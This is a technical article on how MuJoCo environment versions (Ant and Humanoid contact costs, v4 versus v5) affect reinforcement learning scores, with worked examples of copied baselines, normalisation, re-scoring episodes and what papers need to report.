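Ant-v5 returns each reward term separately, so the researchers can compute a common score without the contact cost by summing the other terms over each test episode. Agents in the groups with a contact cost would still train on it. Including the cost in the common score would be harder. Setting its weight to zero also makes the reported cost zero, so the researchers would have to compute it from the contact forces.

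The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. With ten seeds, PPO's standard error on Ant-v4 was 122 points, so individual runs had a standard deviation of about 122 × √10 = 386. If two groups each have n seeds and this much variation, the standard error of their difference is

386 × √(2/n)

With ten seeds per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 173 points. A difference as large as PPO's 1474 would be obvious, and one of 500 would be nearly three standard errors. Each group would need about 780 seeds for a difference of 39 points to equal two standard errors. Training experiments are therefore useful for finding large effects on learning but poorly suited to measuring the contact cost itself, which researchers can obtain directly by adding up the reported costs.

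If the observations caused the drop, a fifth group could help explain why. Instead of the contact forces, its agents would receive 78 random numbers in the same range. A similar drop in that group would suggest that the number of changing inputs is the problem. If only the real forces lowered the score, the cause would have to be something about the forces, such as their sudden jumps at each footfall.

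## What published papers report about versions

Published papers record which version researchers ran and what they knew about it, but their scores are weak evidence of the effect of a version change. Researchers choose the environment, engine, algorithm settings and training length together, so a difference in scores between two papers rarely has a single cause.

PPO results show how large the effects of the other causes can be. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced the MR.Q algorithm, reports results for PPO agents trained for one million steps on v4, with ten seeds per robot. Gao and colleagues' comparison of PPO with AA-PDA used the same version, number of training steps and number of seeds per robot.

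| Robot | PPO in the MR.Q comparison | PPO in the AA-PDA comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1584 | 2590 |
| HalfCheetah | 1744 | 4068 |
| Hopper | 3022 | 2330 |
| Walker2d | 2487 | 3277 |

Both columns use the same environment version, yet one HalfCheetah score is 2.3 times the other. Different implementations probably account for most of the gap. The MR.Q paper used PPO from Stable Baselines 3, a popular library, with its default settings. If one paper had used v3 and the other v5, a reader could easily have attributed the gap to the version.

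The papers and software below are examples and not a count, so they cannot show how common any practice or mistake is.

### Two warnings about MuJoCo 2.0

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) introduced the off-policy algorithm TQC in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*. In the appendix, they caution against using MuJoCo 2.0 with Gym releases up to at least 0.15.4, the newest at the time. They write that this combination sets the contact-force entries of the state to zero and makes the results "incomparable to previous works". They used MuJoCo 1.5 and v3 of the environments.

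A follow-up paper, *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues, 2021), repeats the warning as an observation from the researchers' own experiments and gives it as the reason for staying with MuJoCo 1.5. The two papers share three authors, so the second is not an independent discovery.

The 2020 warning attributes the zero entries to Gym, although the engine had stopped filling the array. More importantly, both warnings mention only the state. The contact cost uses the same array, so the reward would still differ between engines even if the contact inputs were deleted.

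In 2020, Kuznetsov and colleagues compared TQC's highest scores with scores for ARS, a simple random-search algorithm, that they copied from a March 2018 paper. The ARS agents cannot have used MuJoCo 2.0, which came out that October. Kuznetsov and colleagues ran TQC on MuJoCo 1.5, which protected the comparison because the contact cost was subtracted from both algorithms' rewards.

| Robot | ARS | TQC | Gap |
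|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5146 | 9011 | 3865 |
| Humanoid | 11,600 | 13,163 | 1563 |

The contact cost could have changed the gap by at most 39 points on Ant. On Humanoid, the cost may reach a few hundred points, so a run on MuJoCo 2.0 could have made TQC's lead look noticeably larger than it was.

The same paper offers some evidence on whether real contact forces make Ant harder to learn. Its Ant agents observed working contact forces, and after five million steps TQC averaged 8010 and SAC 6160, so observing the forces does not prevent a high score. TrulyPPO, a variant of PPO, averaged about −10. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that PPO did much worse on the Ant version with visible forces, but TrulyPPO might have failed on Ant anyway, since the TQC study had no matching runs without the forces.

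### Agents that do not see the contact forces

Some researchers removed the contact forces from the observations. Experiments with the algorithms MBPO (2019) and REDQ (2021) used versions of Ant and Humanoid without these forces. The removal alone does not show that the algorithms' developers knew about the engine fault, because there are other reasons to leave the forces out.

*For SALE* (2023), which introduced the TD7 algorithm, reports that one of its baselines, OFE, uses only 292 of the 376 observation entries on Humanoid because it drops external forces that are hard to predict. OFE trains a network to predict the robot's next state and gives the learned features to the agent. The 84 dropped entries match the number of contact-force entries. Forces that are always zero would be easy to predict, so this reason applies only in versions where the contact forces work, such as Humanoid-v4.

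Removing the contact forces from the observations makes a v2 or v3 result depend less on the engine version. The agent then gets the same kind of information from MuJoCo 1.5 and 2.0, so extra observations can't cause the large difference in learning that they otherwise might. The only remaining difference is in the contact cost.

### Where SimbaV2's comparison scores come from

Few papers rerun every algorithm that they compare. Lee and colleagues set SimbaV2 beside twelve other algorithms on v4 and copied the scores of ten of them. These came from three papers:

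- SAC, TD3, TD3 with OFE, and TQC come from *For SALE*, which lists Gym 0.25.0 and MuJoCo 2.3.3.
- PPO, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, MR.Q and TD7 come from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which lists Gymnasium 0.29.1 and MuJoCo 3.2.2.
- Simba, the predecessor of SimbaV2, comes from its own paper.

Lee and colleagues ran only CrossQ, BRO and SimbaV2 themselves. They reused TD7 scores that the MR.Q team had obtained from TD7's developers, so those scores probably come from the older software.

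The normalisation also goes back to the TD7 paper. For each robot, Lee and colleagues compute

normalised score = (return − random return) / (TD3 return − random return)

and take both constants from there. The TD3 agents behind them trained on v4 with MuJoCo 2.3.3, and the same constants then serve as a yardstick for agents that trained with MuJoCo 3.2.2.

This mixture does not seem to affect the reward. *For SALE* reports no changes to the state, actions or reward, and the MR.Q experiments used v4 without preprocessing. Lee and colleagues list 27 observation entries for Ant-v4, so the contact-force option was off and their Ant reward included no contact cost. The Humanoid-v4 reward never includes one.

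Copying caused larger problems than the engines did. One is in SAC's Humanoid score, which Lee and colleagues give as 4090 with a confidence interval from 4545 to 5273. The mean lies outside its own interval, whose midpoint is 4909, so somebody probably mistyped the digits. The error also carried over into SAC's average normalised score:

- With 4090 for Humanoid, the average over the five robots is 0.934, the figure in the paper.
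- With 4909, it is 0.966.

SAC still ranks below TD3, which scores 1 by definition. But 819 points is several times the contact cost a running Humanoid would plausibly incur.

MR.Q's scores also differ between the paper that introduced it and the SimbaV2 comparison. Lee and colleagues took scores for four other algorithms from the same source, and those scores match.

| Robot | MR.Q in the SimbaV2 comparison | MR.Q in its own paper |
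|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6989 | 6901 |
| HalfCheetah | 13,305 | 12,939 |
| Hopper | 2684 | 2692 |
| Humanoid | 7259 [5080, 9336] | 10,223 [9929, 10,498] |
| Walker2d | 6629 | 6039 |

Most likely, the MR.Q team repeated its runs and revised the paper after Lee and colleagues had copied the numbers. The difference matters for Humanoid, where SimbaV2 scored about 10,550. SimbaV2 leads MR.Q by about 3,300 points with the copied score but by only about 320 with the score now in the MR.Q paper, and in that case the confidence intervals overlap. Both scores are for Humanoid-v4, so readers can't detect the discrepancy from the environment ID.

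A future paper could make a more serious mistake by running its own algorithm on v5 and copying this collection of v4 scores. SimbaV2's average normalised score is 1.617 and TD7's is 1.570, a lead of 0.047. Because the average covers five robots, a drop of 0.235 on one of them would erase the lead. On Ant, that is

0.235 × 4012 ≈ 940 points

which is about what AA-PDA lost between Ant-v4 and Ant-v5 in Gao and colleagues' experiment. SimbaV2 is a different kind of algorithm and might lose less, or nothing. Still, a version change on one robot could plausibly reverse a ranking based on all five.

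Scores copied from different papers may also reflect different training lengths. TQC's Ant score is 8010 in its own paper, after five million training steps on v3 with MuJoCo 1.5, and 3582 in the SimbaV2 comparison, after one million steps on v4. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to the version alone.

### Papers on v4 beside papers on v5

Papers continued to use v4 after v5 was released in October 2024. The MR.Q paper, published three months later, used Gymnasium 0.29.1, which does not include v5. In 2026, Gao and colleagues still used v4 for their main results and put v5 results in an appendix, while SLM Lab tested its algorithms only on v5. One likely reason to stay with v4 is that researchers can copy existing baseline scores instead of rerunning the baselines on v5.

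Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026) built the robot tasks in *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* on v5, using Gymnasium 1.1.1 and MuJoCo 3.3.0. The paper studies multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives several rewards at once, such as one for speed and one for saving energy. To explain their choice of v5, they cite the Farama Foundation's documentation and write that this version fixes a bug that let unhealthy robots collect rewards, and that it makes the robots harder to control.

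The first reason is accurate but minor, because under default settings the bug changed the total reward by at most one healthy reward per episode. Two of the study's five robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, have no healthy reward.

The second reason is too general, since only Ant's score clearly fell in Gao and colleagues' comparison. The healthy-reward bug is not a strong reason to distrust older scores. There is still a good case for using v5, because it corrects several faults together and the maintainers recommend it.

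Knowing that this study used v5 also tells readers little about the reward, because the researchers split it into their own objectives. They report expected utility, an average over different preferences between the objectives. If the preference weights sum to one, as they do in the paper's definition of the problem, this score should be on the same scale as the return from a single objective. The results differ greatly from the usual returns for these robots.

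| Task | Best expected utility | A good return on the standard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer-2 | 1750 | 111 (AA-PDA) |
| HalfCheetah-2 | 1780 | 17,433 (TD7) |
| Hopper-2 | 5850 | 4054 (SimbaV2) |

The "2" in these names is the number of objectives, so "Hopper-2" does not refer to Hopper-v2. Comparing its score with an ordinary Hopper return would be meaningless, even if both used v5.

Multi-objective papers also use hypervolume, which magnifies small changes in reward. Hypervolume is the size of the region between a set of policies' returns and a fixed reference point. For a single policy with two objectives and a reference point of zero, it is the product of the two returns. If both returns fall by 1 per cent, the hypervolume falls by about 2 per cent. With three objectives, a 1 per cent fall in every return lowers it by about 3 per cent.

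None of this undermines the comparison within the paper, because Zhao and colleagues ran every algorithm in the same environments, with the same reward functions.

### A contact cost that Humanoid-v4 does not charge

A paper can name the right version and still print the wrong reward. Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning*, study financial forecasts and use three MuJoCo tasks as a side test of their algorithms. Their formula for Humanoid-v4 is

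R = w_f F + w_h H − w_ctrl C − w_ctct C_tct

where F is the forward reward, H the healthy reward, C the control cost and C_tct the contact cost. The formula fits Humanoid-v3 and Humanoid-v5, but Humanoid-v4 has no contact cost. The formulas that they print for HalfCheetah-v4 and Hopper-v4 have the right terms.

The mistake is easy to make because the reward formula on the Farama Foundation's Humanoid page includes the contact cost. Humanoid-v4 also includes contact forces in the agent's observations, as Cazaux and colleagues correctly state, so a reader could reasonably assume the reward uses them too.

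The error should not affect how the paper's algorithms rank against one another, because the environment code computes the reward the same way for all of them, regardless of the printed formula. But it could mislead someone comparing these scores with results from Humanoid-v5. They would wrongly conclude from the printed formula that both versions subtract a contact cost and that the scores need no adjustment.

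Researchers also use the reward formula to interpret scores, where an omitted term can matter. In their TQC paper, Kuznetsov and colleagues say that TQC's improvement on Humanoid means twice the running speed of the previous best algorithm, because the robot earns 5 points per step just for staying up. Subtracting 5000 from each return gives a rough check:

- From the highest scores, (13,163 − 5000) / (9411 − 5000) = 1.85.
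- From the average scores, (9540 − 5000) / (7760 − 5000) = 1.64.

The first ratio is close to their claim and the second is well below it. Both are calculated as if the robots stayed up for the whole episode, and they leave out the control and contact costs. On MuJoCo 1.5, a faster robot may land harder and incur a larger contact cost, in which case its speed advantage would be somewhat larger than these ratios suggest.

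### Software that reuses the names

Some scores come from software that shares only a name with Gym's environments. Even if a paper reports the environment ID accurately, readers can then look up the wrong code.

EnvPool runs its older environment IDs on a current version of MuJoCo and apparently lets users switch off the contact-force calculation. An "Ant-v3" score from EnvPool could therefore have been computed with actual contact forces or with zeros, and knowing the MuJoCo version isn't enough to tell which.

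EnvPool's documentation lists 27 observation entries for Ant-v5, compared with 105 in Gymnasium. Either the documentation is out of date or the agent does not see the contact forces. If the list is right and the reward still includes the contact cost, EnvPool's Ant-v5 combines a v5 reward with v4 observations. Agents in EnvPool might then score closer to Ant-v4 levels, and a reader could wrongly attribute the difference to a better algorithm.

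**MushroomRL** stays close to Ant-v4 by default, but its optional contact cost covers only the contact between the torso and the floor. The largest possible cost is then

6 × 0.0005 × 1000 = 3 points per episode

compared with 39 in Gymnasium.

MO-Gymnasium, a library of multi-objective tasks, provides two reward weights that are meant to make its Humanoid reward match that of Humanoid-v5. The standard reward has four terms, so whether two weights are enough depends on which terms each objective includes. That reward is F − C + S, where F is the forward reward, C is the control cost, and S is the healthy reward minus the contact cost.

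- If the two objectives are F + S and −C, weights of 1 and 1 give F − C + S, which is exact.
- If both objectives include S, they are F + S and −C + S. Weights of 1 and 1 now give F − C + 2S.

In the second case the healthy reward counts twice, so a Humanoid that stays up for 1000 steps gains about 5000 extra points, minus the second contact cost. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would correct S but halve the forward reward and the control cost. No pair of weights would be exact unless the library had also rescaled those two terms. Users of the recipe need to know how the code defines the objectives, because the weights alone do not show that the result equals Humanoid-v5.

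### Rewards stored in datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour without acting in the environment during training. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. D4RL is a widely used collection of such records for the MuJoCo robots and other tasks. The environment computed the rewards when the steps were recorded, so installing a newer version of Gym does not change them.

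The finished agent is then tested in a live environment, which may use another version, so one reward formula can shape the agent's training and another can produce its score. Version labels can also refer to different things. In *For SALE*, "v4" refers to the Gym environments and "v2" to the release of the D4RL data.

The contact cost does not affect the most common offline tests. Lee and colleagues used nine D4RL tasks, with three datasets each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. None of these robots has a contact cost in any version, so the change in MuJoCo 2.0 cannot have altered their rewards.

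Walker2d needs more care because v5 raised the friction of its right foot to match that of its left. In v5, an agent that learned from older recordings would have a different grip on that foot, so its score could change for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Papers also copy offline scores from earlier papers. The TD7 paper took its offline baselines from other publications and notes that they may differ in the number of test episodes and seeds. Lee and colleagues then copied four of those baselines, along with TD7's own scores. TD7 averages 87.2 ± 1.6 over the nine tasks and SimbaV2 averages 86.7 ± 1.6, so differences in testing could easily change which ranks first.

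A dataset of Ant behaviour would be more vulnerable. If somebody recorded it with Ant-v2 and MuJoCo 2.0, the stored rewards would include no contact cost and all 84 contact inputs would be zero. If an agent trained on this data then ran on MuJoCo 1.5, the environment would subtract a small contact cost from its reward. The agent's network could also respond unpredictably to the contact inputs, since they never varied in training.

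## Ways to compare returns across versions

In the GitHub thread where pratikac had reported zero contact forces, another user asked whether readers could still trust papers that had used MuJoCo 2.0, and named Ant-v2, Hopper-v2 and HalfCheetah-v2. The contact-force fault does not affect Hopper or HalfCheetah, but it makes Ant and Humanoid returns harder to compare.

The user tarod13 replied that comparisons between methods on the same environments were as valid as any others, while comparisons with results from earlier MuJoCo versions were "pointless". The first user accepted this but worried that papers using MuJoCo 2.0 might find algorithm Y better than algorithm X, although X would still perform better on MuJoCo 1.5.

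A fair test on MuJoCo 2.0 can show which of two algorithms is better on that version, even if the ranking doesn't hold on the other engine version. To find out whether it holds, researchers would have to train both algorithms on both versions and check whether the ranking reverses.

The closest existing evidence is Gao and colleagues' comparison of Ant-v4 with Ant-v5. Ant-v4 resembles Ant-v2 on MuJoCo 2.0, and Ant-v5 resembles Ant-v2 on MuJoCo 1.5. AA-PDA led PPO by 979 points on v4 and by 1510 on v5. The lead grew by 531 ± 468 points (two standard errors), but the ranking stayed the same. This comparison covers only one pair of algorithms, whose returns were already far apart on v4.

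A reversal between two close algorithms would be hard to detect. If individual runs vary as much as PPO's did on Ant-v4, with a standard deviation of 386 points, and each of the four groups has n seeds, the standard error of the change in the lead is

386 × √(4/n)

With ten seeds per group, the standard error of the difference in mean return is 244 points. Detecting a change of 200 points at two standard errors would take about 60 seeds per group.

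tarod13 also suggested that Ant might be harder on MuJoCo 2.0 because the agent receives less information. Gao and colleagues' results point the other way, since both algorithms scored higher without the contact forces. And "pointless" is too strong for comparisons between versions in general. Researchers have four ways to attempt them, and each works under some conditions.

### Comparing only within a paper

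The simplest remedy is to compare algorithms only by their ranking within each paper. This works if the researchers ran every algorithm themselves in the same set-up, but many did not. Lee and colleagues, for example, copied the scores of ten of their twelve comparison algorithms.

Even when researchers run all the experiments themselves, the scores they compare can come from different implementations of the same algorithm. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identified 23 papers that treated such implementations as equivalent. One of these papers used different SAC implementations for its single-agent and multi-agent experiments, then compared the results.

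Too few seeds can also produce a false difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah-v1, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

The remedy also doesn't let readers combine rankings from papers that use different versions. If one paper finds algorithm A better than B on Ant-v3 and another finds B better than C on Ant-v5, A is not necessarily better than C on either version.

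### Rerunning the baselines

A researcher can compare results from two papers by rerunning the older algorithm in the newer paper's set-up. This takes computing time and the original code, preferably with its original settings. The comparison is misleading if the rerun reproduces the older algorithm poorly, because a weak baseline makes the new algorithm look better than it is. Henderson and colleagues therefore advise checking that a new implementation of a baseline matches the original code's results, where those are available.

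Rerunning the baseline on its old version first helps show whether a gap in scores comes from the environment version or from the code and settings. Suppose a published Ant-v3 score is 4000 and the rerun scores 2800 on Ant-v5. If the rerun also scores 2800 on Ant-v3, the code or settings probably account for the gap, but if it scores 4000 on Ant-v3, the change in version is the more likely cause.

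The old versions are still available, but they take some work to install. The Farama Foundation's *Installation* page for Gymnasium-Robotics lists the latest mujoco-py bindings and older ones, which do not support version 3 of Cython, a tool for compiling Python extensions. A researcher who wants to reproduce a score that included the contact cost needs a mujoco-py release below 2.0.

With newer versions, matching the engine exactly is probably less important. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared v4 and v5 tasks across six combinations of Gymnasium and MuJoCo versions, with MuJoCo ranging from 2.3.7 to 3.10.0. Of 75 pairs, 26 differed by rounding errors smaller than 10⁻¹³. However, the MuJoCo tasks were a robot arm and two pendulums, none of which has a contact cost. A test that compares only motion would also have missed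 the loss of contact forces in MuJoCo 2.0.

### Re-scoring recorded behaviour

Re-scoring needs no new training. If a researcher has saved the reward terms of an episode, they can add them up again under another version's formula. For Ant with default settings, the conversion from v5 to v4 is

v4 return = v5 return + total contact cost + 1 if the robot fell

The last term restores the healthy reward that versions before v5 gave on the step of a fall.

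A hypothetical Ant runs at an average of 4 m/s and falls on its 700th step. Its control cost averages 0.8 per step and its contact cost averages 0.006.

| Term | Ant-v5 | Ant-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reward | 699 | 700 |
| Forward reward | 2800 | 2800 |
| Control cost | −560 | −560 |
| Contact cost | −4.2 | none |
| Return | 2934.8 | 2940.0 |

The two returns differ by 5.2 points, 4.2 from the contact cost and 1 from the fall.

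The opposite conversion is harder because Ant-v4 does not compute a contact cost by default. If the trained agent is still available, the easiest solution is to run it in Ant-v5 with `include_cfrc_ext_in_observation` set to False. The agent then gets the 27 inputs it was trained on, and the environment calculates the contact cost and reports it separately.

Recordings from before v5 also contain faulty entries in `info`, the diagnostic values the environment returns at each step. According to the Farama Foundation, Ant's `reward_ctrl` entry sometimes held the contact cost instead of the control cost. This presumably happened only with contact forces switched on, since Ant-v4 otherwise has no contact cost to store. If each step had a control cost of 0.9 and a contact cost of 0.006, the entry would be too small by 0.894. A researcher who relied on it would overestimate the return over 1000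 steps by 894 points, far more than the correction they were trying to make.

Researchers can recalculate the control cost as 0.5 times the sum of the squared actions, but they have to use the actions the agent sent, before MuJoCo clips them to the allowed range. *CRAX* (2026), which compared a version of the Ant task on two simulation backends, notes that unclipped actions incur a large control cost before MuJoCo clips them. If an agent sends a torque of 3 to a joint with a limit of 1, the environment subtracts 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 from the reward, while the clipped action would give a control cost of 0.5.

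Older recordings also store the forward reward under two names, `reward_forward` and `forward_reward`, so a program that sums every reward entry would count it twice. The Farama Foundation's v5 announcement also mentions a `reward_ctrl` entry that was not multiplied by its weight. The Ant changelog does not list this error, so it probably affected other tasks.

If the forward reward is missing, the robot's positions can replace it. The speeds add up to the total distance divided by the step's duration, so the Ant in the example, which covered 140 metres, earned 140 / 0.05 = 2800. Two faults in the older position data make this slightly inexact:

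- The recorded position lags by one simulation step of 0.01 seconds. At 4 m/s, that is 0.04 metres, or 0.8 points.
- Before v5, `info` was empty when an episode began, so the starting position may be missing. It lies within 0.1 metres of zero, which leaves an uncertainty of 2 points either way.

Both are negligible over a whole episode, but on Ant they are about as large as the contact cost itself. A good final check is to apply the original version's formula to the repaired terms. The result should equal the reward the environment returned at each step.

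### What re-scoring cannot undo

Re-scoring accounts for the scoring effect of a version change but not the learning effect, which can be large. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with PPO on Ant, the agents trained on v5 averaged 1115 points. Re-scoring them for v4 could add at most 39 points for the contact cost and 1 for the fall, for a total of at most 1155. The agents trained on v4 averaged 2590, so the re-scored figure would underestimate PPO's Ant-v4 result by more than 1400 points.

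Running the v5 agents in Ant-v4 would not help either. Even if a researcher supplied the contact inputs that Ant-v4 leaves out, the agents would still have the gaits they learned in v5.

### Normalising by reference scores

Many papers rescale returns using two reference scores. Lee and colleagues used the scores of random actions and TD3. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same formula, but replaces TD3 with an expert policy and multiplies the result by 100. The D4RL benchmark fixed both reference scores in advance.

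Normalising with fixed references only changes the units. Everyone subtracts one fixed number and divides by another, so any effect of the version remains in the score. *RN-D* (2026) uses the same v4 reference table as Lee and colleagues, which is reasonable because its agents also ran on v4. Applying that table to v5 returns would make them look comparable to v4 results even though they aren't.

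The alternative is to measure the reference scores again on each version. *ProDVI* (2026) did this for v5, but used Deep-TD3, a variant of TD3 with larger networks.

| Robot | Random, v4 table | Random, v5 | TD3, v4 table | Deep-TD3, v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −70.3 | −0.6 | 3942 | 3908 |
| HalfCheetah | −289.4 | −265.0 | 10,574 | 13,528 |
| Hopper | 18.8 | 25.1 | 3226 | 3009 |
| Humanoid | 120.4 | 92.2 | 5165 | 2897 |
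| Walker2d | 2.8 | 5.1 | 3946 | 4831 |

These columns do not measure the effect of v5. HalfCheetah's reward and observations are the same in both versions, yet its reference is 28 per cent higher in the last column, so the difference must come from the algorithm, its implementation or chance. The scales still differ so much that a Humanoid return of 5165 scores 1.00 with the v4 table and 1.81 with the v5 references, and a paper could describe either score as normalised by a form of TD3.

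Even with the same reference algorithm on both versions, normalising works only if changing the version scales every algorithm's returns by the same factor. This did not hold on Ant, where AA-PDA's lead over PPO grew from 38 to 135 per cent, so PPO would have been a poor reference for converting scores between versions.

### Version effects beside other disagreements

Scores often differ for reasons unrelated to the environment. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO from two codebases, rllab and OpenAI Baselines, on v1 of the environments. On HalfCheetah, rllab's version averaged 3576 and the Baselines version 1046. On Hopper, the Baselines version did better, averaging 2965 to rllab's 2021. The two implementations differed in design. For example, rllab's version estimated future rewards with a linear function, while the Baselines version used a neural network.

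| What differed | Algorithm and robot | Higher score | Lower score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase | TRPO, HalfCheetah-v1 | 3576 | 1046 | 3.4 |
| Codebase | TRPO, Hopper-v1 | 2965 | 2021 | 1.5 |
| Paper | PPO, HalfCheetah-v4 | 4068 | 1744 | 2.3 |
| Version | PPO, Ant-v4 and v5 | 2590 | 1115 | 2.3 |
| Version | AA-PDA, Ant-v4 and v5 | 3568 | 2625 | 1.4 |

Changing the version affects returns on Ant about as much as using someone else's code does. For the other robots, v5 made no clear difference, so the choice of code matters more.

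Hundal and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale by comparing five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three of them reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, and the other two in less than 15 per cent. The better three still differed significantly from one another in nine games.

In three of those nine games, the apparent difference between PPO implementations came from the environment's limit on frames per episode. OpenAI Baselines used Gym, which allowed more than 108,000 frames, while the other two implementations used Gymnasium, which stopped at 108,000. When the researchers set the same limit for all three implementations, Baselines' average score in Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 0.85 million, and the significant differences in the three games disappeared.

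They also used a different implementation to repeat three HalfCheetah experiments from a 2017 study of DDPG, an off-policy algorithm. Two of the three conclusions changed. The original study had found one network size and one reward scale clearly best, but in the repeat each tied with an alternative. The third conclusion, about how much data to use per update, did not change.

*Can we hop in general?* trained algorithms on Gym's Hopper and the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, with 30 seeds, and found that their rankings changed between the two. On Gym's version, the model-based algorithms MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, they earned no reward, while SAC learned a little.

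The DeepMind Hopper has an extra joint and a different reward, and its episodes continue after a fall. The researchers switched off termination in Gym's Hopper to test whether continuing after a fall caused the result. MBPO then performed poorly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so termination alone does not explain the result. The worry in pratikac's thread is therefore realistic for large changes to a task, but not for one as small as the change from Hopper-v4 to Hopper-v5.

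### What a paper must state

Other researchers can reuse a return only if they can work out which reward produced it. That takes five facts.

| Fact | Example | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Environment ID | Ant-v5 | the default reward formula and observations |
| Package version | Gymnasium 1.1.1 | which edits the environment's code and robot model include |
| Engine version | MuJoCo 3.3.0 | in v2 and v3, whether the contact forces work |
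| Non-default arguments | `contact_cost_weight=0` | how the reward or observations depart from the defaults |
| Reward terms | average total of each term per episode | what the return consists of |

Some papers already give the first three. Zhao and colleagues state the versions in the table's examples, and *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also lists its Python, NumPy and PyTorch versions. Papers need to give the package's name as well as its version number, because EnvPool runs old IDs such as Ant-v3 on newer code.

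Arguments passed to the environment can also change the reward, and they are easy to overlook. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026) lists 111 observations for Ant-v4, whereas the default is 27. The reward included a contact cost if the researchers switched on `use_contact_forces`, but not if they copied the number from an older version's documentation. A paper can prevent this ambiguity by listing the arguments used or stating that there were none.

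Software can record much of this automatically. *Minari* (2026) describes a library for offline datasets that stores the environment's specification with the data and can rebuild the environment from it. Creators can also list the required package versions, which the library compares with the installed ones. The Farama Foundation's *Medium* page documents one such dataset, recorded in Ant-v5. The page gives the ID, the step limit of 1000 and an empty list of arguments, which confirms that the defaults applied, but it does not give a MuJoCo version.

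The reward terms should come from the environment's output, not its documentation, because a printed formula can include a cost that the environment never subtracts, as the Humanoid-v4 formula in Cazaux and colleagues' paper does. For Ant-v5, the averages of the four reward terms and the share of test episodes that ended in a fall are enough. If the contact cost averages 5 points and 20 per cent of episodes end in a fall, the same behaviour would have earned 5.2 points more under the default Ant-v4 formula.
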